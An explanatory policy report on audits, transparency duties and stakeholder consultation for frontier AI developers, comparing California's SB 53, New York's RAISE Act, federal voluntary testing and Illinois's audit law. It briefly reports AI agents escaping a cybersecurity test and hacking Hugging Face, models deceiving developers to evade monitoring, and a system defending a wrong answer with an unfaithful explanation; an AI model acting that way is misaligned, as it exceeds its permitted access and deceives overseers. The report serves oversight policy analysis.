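# Compulsory audits, explanation duties and stakeholder consultation for developers of foundation models

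## Background: models, audits and explanations

Governments have begun to require developers of the largest foundation models to submit to outside checks, to explain their models and the decisions people make with them, and to consult the people their models affect. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, so one model may summarise contracts, write software and draft replies to patients. The nearest term in the European Union's AI Act is "general-purpose AI model", and the Act labels the most capable of these as posing "systemic risk". American lawmakers have mostly targeted "frontier models", which they define as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes private audits of the leading developers, instead defines the frontier by performance and includes any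 general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. The two definitions can classify the same model differently, since a developer may match last year's leaders with much less computing than they used.

### How developers build and release a model

A foundation model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. Training software, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by repeatedly feeding examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. Most of the difficulty of explaining a model's output arises because nobody wrote the model as a list of instructions.

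The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers and data workers first collect, clean and filter the data. In pre-training, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a "base model". Post-training refines the base model using narrower data, rewards for wanted outputs and penalties for unwanted ones. The developer then combines the model with other software, deploys the result, and continues to monitor and update it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

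A system combines one or more models with other components. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI has joined several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and content filters. When such a system refuses a dangerous request, an outsider cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore include a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed among the things an auditor may need.

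Developers release models with either closed or open weights. With a closed-weight model, customers send requests to the company's computers and the weights stay there. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and the developer cannot take them back. A company may also keep a model for its own staff, in which case outsiders may not know it exists.

### What only the developer can see

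Someone with an ordinary account sees a system's inputs and outputs. The developer also has the training data, the training records, the test results it chose not to publish, the logs of customer use, and the minutes of the meeting where managers approved the release.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their foundation models. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2025 index used rewritten indicators and included new companies, but most of the companies scored in both years did score lower. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and with what effect. No company adequately disclosed how far its training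 data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. This weakens even the results that companies do publish, because a high score means little if the model was trained on the questions.

Publishing a model's weights does not tell outsiders how the model was trained. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 on the index.

Developers have good reasons for some of the secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone break it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

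There is also much that the developer does not know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood and warns that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens after it. An auditor with full access can uncover what a developer knows but has not disclosed, but questions that nobody can yet answer require research, and more access may or may not help with that.

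### Audits, evaluations and assessments

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that people in policy debates use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably, so those who agree on a word expect different things from it.

The standard definition of an audit comes from outside AI. The international standard, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or the organization's own policies. In an audit of an AI developer, therefore, someone outside the company makes a structured check of its claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and signs a report on the results.

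An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks and it completes 30. That result by itself is neither a pass nor a fail. An auditor would ask whether the tester used the same version that the company released, whether the company reported the result honestly, and whether 30 crosses a limit set by the company or the law. "Assessment" is the umbrella term for all such work. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) applies it to outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify. An audit that relies on a flawed evaluation is flawed too, and the paper cautions that it is still notoriously hard to build an evaluation that measures what its makers want it to measure.

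Audits also differ in the standard the auditor applies. In a compliance audit, the auditor asks whether the developer did what the law and its own published safety framework require. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor asks whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework requires. A developer with a weak framework could pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy assessment on the same evidence.

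In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. The evaluation group METR generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities. When METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence that Anthropic had largely put together. Buck thinks the two jobs take different skills and may belong in different organizations, and he finds it odd that writers on auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, so often treat them as one. He has a point about the skills, but an analyst who can never commission a test has to take the developer's facts on trust, so any audit law has to address both jobs.

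ISO classifies audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organization checks itself or has someone do so on its behalf. Customers, and others with an interest in the organization, conduct second-party audits. ANSI, the American standards institute, gives the example of a manufacturer that inspects a supplier of components. A bank that inspects an AI developer's security before licensing its model would also be conducting a second-party audit. Independent auditing organizations and government agencies conduct third-party audits. Under this scheme, a state inspector and a private audit firm are both third parties, although many people who call for "third-party audits" of AI mean only audits by private firms.

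An audit by an outsider is not necessarily independent. ANSI points out that consultants can perform a first-party audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes some outside assessments as serving more to add expertise or capacity to the developer's own testing than to check its safety claims. Bogen's criteria for independence are more useful than the label. She looks at who decides which systems the assessor examines and what the assessor may ask, and who controls whether the findings are made public.

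### Process, model and product

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test, before release, whether each new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. A hospital later builds an appointment assistant on one of those models. Three auditors could each examine a different question about this case.

- An auditor of the company's process reads records and interviews staff. Did the team run the promised tests in time, and did anyone have the authority to stop the release?
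- An auditor of the model's behaviour sets it hacking tasks. How many does it complete, and does rewording the request get around its refusals?
- An auditor of the deployed product tries out the hospital's assistant. Does it show one patient's appointments to another, or offer someone with chest pain a slot in three weeks?

Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. A developer may have run every test on schedule and still released a dangerous model, if its framework allowed that. An assistant can also be badly built even if the model it uses is harmless.

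*Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes governance audits, model audits and application audits, and argues that each is necessary and that they work only in coordination. Model audits are difficult because auditors usually ask whether a thing is fit for its purpose, and a foundation model has no single purpose. The paper therefore proposes examining features that matter across many uses, such as how well the model handles unexpected input, how easily someone can extract private training data from it, and how often it produces falsehoods. Application audits have a known purpose to work from, but they have to continue after launch because uses and effects change. The three types overlap in places. Training data, for example, concerns both governance and model audits, because it is a matter of company procedure and also a cause of the model's behaviour.

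Audit laws for foundation model developers apply mainly to the process and the model. Brundage and colleagues choose this focus because a fix made by the developer reaches every product built on the model. They leave products such as the hospital's assistant to separate checks in each sector. They also warn against auditing the model alone. Good behavior in tests offers no protection if a thief can copy the model's weights. There is a separate dispute over how much an auditor must see to answer each kind of question, from outputs alone to the weights and the company's records.

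### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a model or its developer. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, which is less than one per cent of the American threshold for a frontier model. Wan and colleagues report that in 2025 the company no longer disclosed its training compute. A regulator can use this figure to decide which rules apply, but not to explain any particular answer the model gives. Writers disagree about whether telling a regulator in private counts as transparency. Brundage and colleagues use the word only for facts that a company makes fully public.

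Explainability is the ability to give a person a usable reason for an output or a decision. If a bank uses a model to help decide on a loan and tells a rejected applicant that her debts are too high for her income, she can correct the figure or pay off a debt. But the stated reason may not be the real one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system that did not reason step by step answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. This fluent defence is not evidence that the answer is right, or even that the system reached it that way. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it identifies what caused the output.

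Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find what computation produced its behaviour. For example, a researcher might find that the first layers of an image model respond to edges and deeper ones to whole faces. A finding like that would be of little use to the refused applicant, but it might help an expert check whether the bank's stated reason was the true one.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

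The people with a stake in a foundation model include its users and the businesses that build on it, like the hospital above. They depend on the developer for facts they cannot check themselves. Workers also have a stake, whether they label the training data, work for the developer as engineers, or see their jobs change when an employer adopts the model. Affected communities are people on whom others use the model, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with it. They may never have opened the product, so they cannot protect themselves by closing an account. Researchers want access to models to test and study them. Governments both regulate and buy models.

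According to Bogen, commercial developers tend to treat assessment as a voluntary way to manage business risk, while public interest advocates want to understand effects on society and give regulators something to enforce. Who a developer should consult also depends on the question. Bogen gives the example of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A developer needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they test to discover harms nobody has thought of, but it may do better with a few specialists to check whether a particular safeguard works.

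### Five positions

There are five competing positions on how to arrange all this. They differ first of all in who does the checking, and a legislature can adopt more than one. Illinois has passed a law requiring a yearly private audit, and the EU has given the European Commission inspection powers. A system card, mentioned in the first row, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

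| Position | Who checks | Against what standard | Who receives the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication and voluntary testing | The developer, with any outside testers it invites | The developer's own framework | The public, through the framework and system cards |
| Yearly compliance audit | A private auditor | The law and the developer's own framework | The developer and the state; how much the public sees depends on the law |
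| Licensed verification | A private body that a government has licensed or designated | Whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework says | The developer and the government behind the licence |
| Public inspection | A public authority | The statute and the rules under it | The authority itself, which can act on what it finds |
| A formal role for outsiders | Independent researchers and affected people | No single standard; they report the flaws and harms they find | The developer, regulators and the public |

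## Publication and voluntary testing without compulsory audits

Most opponents of compulsory audits accept some regulation. They would have developers publish their safety frameworks and test results, report serious incidents, and voluntarily let government testers examine new models, but they object to a legal duty to let an outsider check all this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists laws and bills in five states as signs of an emerging consensus on published frameworks, so the dispute is mostly about what should follow publication.

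In 2026 this position's main defenders are trade associations and the White House. The leading developers have partly abandoned it. According to MLex (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law that requires audits, although both would prefer Congress to set the rules.

### The case for waiting

BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association, argues that California is creating an auditing regime before the infrastructure to support it exists. Its head of state government relations, David London, told the press that AI standards "are still developing through national and international efforts" and that a separate state regime would add fragmentation. Auditors of frontier models have no settled rule for how much help with a cyberattack is too much, as financial auditors do for what counts as revenue. Qualified auditors are also scarce, as even legislators who want audits concede.

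If the tests are unreliable, a signed audit report could also make a model look safer than anyone knows it to be. Customers and legislators might then be less cautious than they should be. This worry is reasonable because it is still hard to build an evaluation that measures what its makers intend.

Rules written now may also become outdated. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends disclosure by arguing that the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. It says legislators should first collect information and then write rules for the risks that developers have encountered. Brookings, another think tank, also describes disclosure as a way to gather the information that future policy will need.

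Compulsory audits also raise concerns about secrecy and cost. Every outsider who sees a model's weights or unpublished safeguards could leak them. The National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade association, says in its *Response to WH Executive Order* (2026) that any federal framework should protect intellectual property and "work for companies of all sizes". It also wants one national standard in place of differing state laws. Its point about size is a weaker objection to audits that cover only the largest developers. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and legislators could limit an audit duty in the same way.

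The lack of agreed standards is a strong objection to adequacy assessments, in which the assessor decides what is safe enough, but a much weaker one to compliance audits. A compliance auditor needs only the law and the developer's own framework, and both already exist. Both kinds of audit carry a risk of leaks. Both also carry a risk of false assurance, since a developer can comply perfectly with a weak framework.

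### What California requires instead

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is built around "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

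- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Large frontier developers, those above the revenue limit, must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, secure unreleased weights, use outside assessors and manage the risks of models that only their own staff use. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the law does not require them to hire outside assessors.

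Developers publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers list only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

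Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers that break these rules, lie about their compliance or depart from their own framework face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover.

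SB 53 already makes a broken promise punishable, but it assigns no one to check, before suspicion arises, whether a developer has kept its promises.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law, but it is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The final text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

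| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
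| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Compulsory audit | None | None |

New York's developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, whereas California's need only describe how they approach it. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the new office every two years and help pay the office's running costs. The office can make rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. This power could matter more than the higher fines, because officials who find the published frameworks too vague could respond without waiting for a new statute. But the Act gives the office no express power to order an audit.

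### How legislators dropped the audit clauses

Both states came close to requiring audits. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down, and risk assessments and safeguards subject to third-party auditing. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

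Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed with Wiener that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he did not say that California should wait for a disaster. But he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. In his veto message, he also criticised the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He was objecting to the bill's evidence and scope, not arguing that outside audits do not work. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by the computing used to train them.

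An audit duty briefly returned in July 2025, when the Assembly committee proposed adding yearly third-party audits to SB 53 to check whether developers complied with their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no audit clause. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless amended. But they took those positions on a draft without audits, so the audit clause cannot have been their only complaint.

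Legislators also reduced what developers must disclose. The July draft would have required a developer to state how much access it gave outside assessors before release, whether they were independent, and what limits it placed on their work or on what they could reveal. The enacted law requires only a summary of the extent of the assessors' involvement. Readers of a transparency report may therefore learn that an outside group tested the model but not, for example, that it had only three days.

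New York also dropped a proposed audit requirement. In June 2025 its legislators were still considering yearly third-party audits. The final Act omits both the audits and the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and sets lower fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

The federal government has chosen voluntary testing. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, after backing away from an expected order in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing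 or approval before release.

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

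Older voluntary agreements cover more kinds of risk. They are between major developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests models before release. The agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June order does not mention CAISI and gives the institute only a consulting role, although the law firm thinks the new assessments may build on CAISI's work.

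Government testers have the advantage of classified knowledge that a private auditor would struggle to obtain, but the public has little means of judging their results. The White House announced that it had met its August deadline for the voluntary framework, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Secrecy about the cyber tests themselves is easy to defend, but an attacker would seem to gain little from knowing which companies had agreed to take part.

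In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, independent assessments, and a board-level committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the pact "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models.

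The pact is hard to reconcile with the argument for waiting until auditors and standards mature. The companies have promised something worthless if auditors and standards are still too immature for audits to be useful. If independent audits are already useful, immaturity is a reason to write an audit law carefully, and the case for keeping audits voluntary has to rest on cost, secrecy or the danger of settling the rules too early.

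### What disclosure has yielded

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best measure of what companies disclose voluntarily. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. The 2024 rise came when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. Even allowing for the changes in method, there is no sign of steady improvement.

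The 2025 scores came before SB 53 took effect, so they are not evidence against compulsory disclosure. But a company could comply fully with the law and still score badly, because SB 53 does not require transparency reports to cover training data, computing resources or the effects of a model's use, where the index found the largest gaps.

Incident reporting had an early test in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given how the law defines incidents. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm is reportable if it results from a catastrophic risk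 coming true, which implies mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the incident is reportable only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill's July 2025 draft also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and might well have applied to the hack.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, so voluntary publication worked better here than the legal duty. However, Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack. A developer has little reason to include a dispute like that in a system card. An auditor who could interview staff and read internal records might have found it, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the hack.

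In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026) examined SB 53 a year after its passage. They call the law a critical first step that generates evidence for later policy, and conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Basic choices remain open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, and it is too early for much evidence about whether SB 53 has made any model safer. The state's first public summary of anonymised incident reports is not due until 2027.

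### "Trust but verify"

The Carnegie title comes from the main reply to the case for publication alone. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they answered in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended more disclosure as a first step. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, they argued that a government can rely on an industry's expertise if it also has robust ways to verify the industry's safety claims independently. They recommended third-party evaluations, legal protection for the evaluators, and protection for whistleblowers.

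Newsom said on signing SB 53 that it "strikes that balance" between public protection and a thriving industry, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law trusts developers but does little to verify what they say. Ziosi and her co-authors write that it empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but the text gives officials only reports and a right to sue, with no right to inspect a model or a company's records. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that, with no systematic way to check compliance, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough."

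The critics are right on this point. Under SB 53 the developer writes the framework, runs or commissions the tests, summarises the results and decides what to redact, so a reader cannot tell a careful summary from a flattering one. The penalty for false statements helps only if someone inside the company notices a problem and reports it, or if the harm becomes public.

The reply leaves open what form verification should take. Bommasani and colleagues expressly took no position on any bill, and their argument could support government inspectors or protected outside researchers as easily as a yearly private audit. Newsom has since moved towards requiring verification. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors embedded in companies, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.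 The recommendations were due on 16 November. For now, no California law requires a developer to undergo an audit.

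## Yearly compliance audits by a private auditor

Illinois has enacted the audit requirement that California and New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, the largest developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law and their own safety frameworks, though they will still decide what commitments those frameworks contain.

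### The case for checking developers' own promises

Advocates of yearly private audits borrow the idea from financial auditing. A large company prepares its own accounts, and an outside firm examines the records behind them and signs an opinion, putting its reputation at risk if the opinion is wrong. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example only partly supports the idea, since the risk to its reputation did not stop a leading firm from approving false accounts.

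New York senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored a similar bill, makes the fullest argument for audits in a memo reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*. He writes that large developers already publish audited financial statements and that his bill "simply applies the same logic" to safety plans. Without a verifier, he argues, disputes about whether a company kept its promises are argued in the press, and the Attorney General may lack the resources to investigate every developer. He also argues that companies cut corners because they think their rivals are doing so. If he is right, audits would help careful developers by giving them some assurance that their rivals are not cutting corners.

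That may be partly why two leading developers supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic said the bill "takes the safety practices leading labs already follow voluntarily" and makes them a baseline for everyone, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Cesar Fernandez, an Anthropic official, added that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more and more." Ann O'Leary of OpenAI wrote in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that the state "will not have to rely on companies simply asserting" their compliance.

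OpenAI also wants to limit what states do. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists audits, published frameworks and incident reports as the essential elements that states should copy from one another until Congress acts. He warns against "policy creep" beyond them and says states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A compliance audit fits these aims because it adds a check without letting a state decide how safe a model must be.

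The bill's sponsors spoke more about public trust. Senator Mary Edly-Allen compared the industry to "the Wild Wild West" and wanted "a road map for responsible innovation to prevent catastrophic risks". At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech said that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards "so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

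The audit cannot fully justify that trust. Accounting rules limit how a company may present its finances, but an AI developer writes most of the standard that its auditor applies. Even Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could keep all its promises and still release something risky.

### What section 10(d) requires

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the audit duty on "large frontier developers". The Act defines these by the same thresholds as California and New York: more than 10^26 training operations and more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the preceding calendar year.

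The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. The Act takes effect a year earlier, when developers must start filing disclosure statements and protecting whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An early version of the bill contained little about the auditor. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, complained that he saw nothing in it to stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the job (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Legislators then added rules on competence, the contents of the report and the protection of secrets, partly at the request of Anthropic and Secure AI. The auditor must now have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting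 with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but it may not make payment or the amount depend on the results.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or direct testing of a model. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. These limits must serve a purpose such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but the Act provides no procedure for an auditor who thinks they go too far.

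The auditor's report must contain:

1. A description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10.
2. Any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for them, and recommendations for improvement.
3. A detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough power.
4. A list of the people who worked on the audit.
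5. The auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have.
6. The methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.
7. The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

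Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer is liable if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework, so the audit report may become evidence against the company that paid for it. Withholding materials from the auditor is not a listed violation, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without those materials does not meet the requirements of section 10(d). The fines are small for companies of this size, since $3 million is 0.6 per cent of the revenue at which the duty begins.

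### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company called Larkfield trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027 but has only $400 million in revenue that year. In 2028 its revenue rises to $620 million. Larkfield promises in its framework that outside biologists will spend three weeks testing each new model before release.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2029 | Larkfield becomes a large frontier developer because of its 2028 revenue. It has no grace period for publishing its framework or filing its disclosure statement. |
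| 1 April 2029 | The 90 days end and the audit duty begins. Larkfield hires an auditor. |
| 4 June 2029 | Larkfield releases a new model. Its transparency report mentions that outside biologists helped to test it. |
| 14 September 2029 | The auditor delivers the signed report. |
| 14 October 2029 | Larkfield reaches its deadline for publishing the summary and the redacted report, and for sending the redacted copy to the state. |

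The auditor finds in the test records that the biologists had nine days to test the model, because managers moved the release forward to beat a competitor. The auditor reports this as a material deviation and recommends that nobody be able to shorten a test without the safety chief's written approval. The Attorney General can now sue. Larkfield can redact what the biologists tried to make the model do, but it would struggle to justify redacting the number of days.

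Under California's law, officials would probably have learned about the nine days only if an employee had told them. Through the audit, the public learns about the shortened test, but more than four months after the model's release, which the auditor had no power to delay. Because the Act does not define "substantially complied", the auditor might still reach a favourable conclusion despite the missing days.

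Larkfield's audit could have taken much longer. The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it sets no deadline for finishing the work and does not specify what period the audit must cover. If today's large developers hire auditors on 1 January 2028 and the work takes as long as Larkfield's, the first reports will appear around July 2028. Those auditors will be able to examine only a few months of compliance with the Illinois framework duty. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the duty begins, which would at least show which records are missing while there is time to start keeping them.

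### What the Act leaves out

The Act limits the audit to section 10, though some summaries by law firms give the impression that the auditor checks compliance with the whole Act. Section 10 covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, and the whistleblower protections are in section 20. An auditor can check whether a developer followed the incident procedures in its framework, but does not have to check whether it told the state in time.

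Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets developers comply with a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires equivalent or stricter audits that cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment. The voluntary tests in President Trump's June 2026 order would not meet this condition.

State officials have no clear right to read the full audit report. They receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access, the Act again gives them the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them. The Attorney General could presumably demand one in a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, the developer decides what to redact after the auditor has finished, and nobody outside the company has to check those redactions until the next year's audit.

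No public body licenses the auditors. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that in American financial auditing refers to an established set of written rules. The Act does not identify equivalent rules for frontier model safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) suggests that the state agency could issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The Act gives the agency no express power to set binding audit standards.

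Opponents thought this was reason enough to reject the clause. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told a Senate committee that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. An auditor can check whether the biologists had three weeks or nine days without a national standard. Her objection is stronger when auditors assess internal controls, because two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a safety chief has enough power.

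Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Didech said that legislators had looked into this and kept the audit clause because small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits. The NYU center adds that the law will create demand for auditors and standards, and that the 2028 start gives them time to develop. It seems reasonable to expect enough auditors by then, since the law covers few companies and a few capable firms could audit them all.

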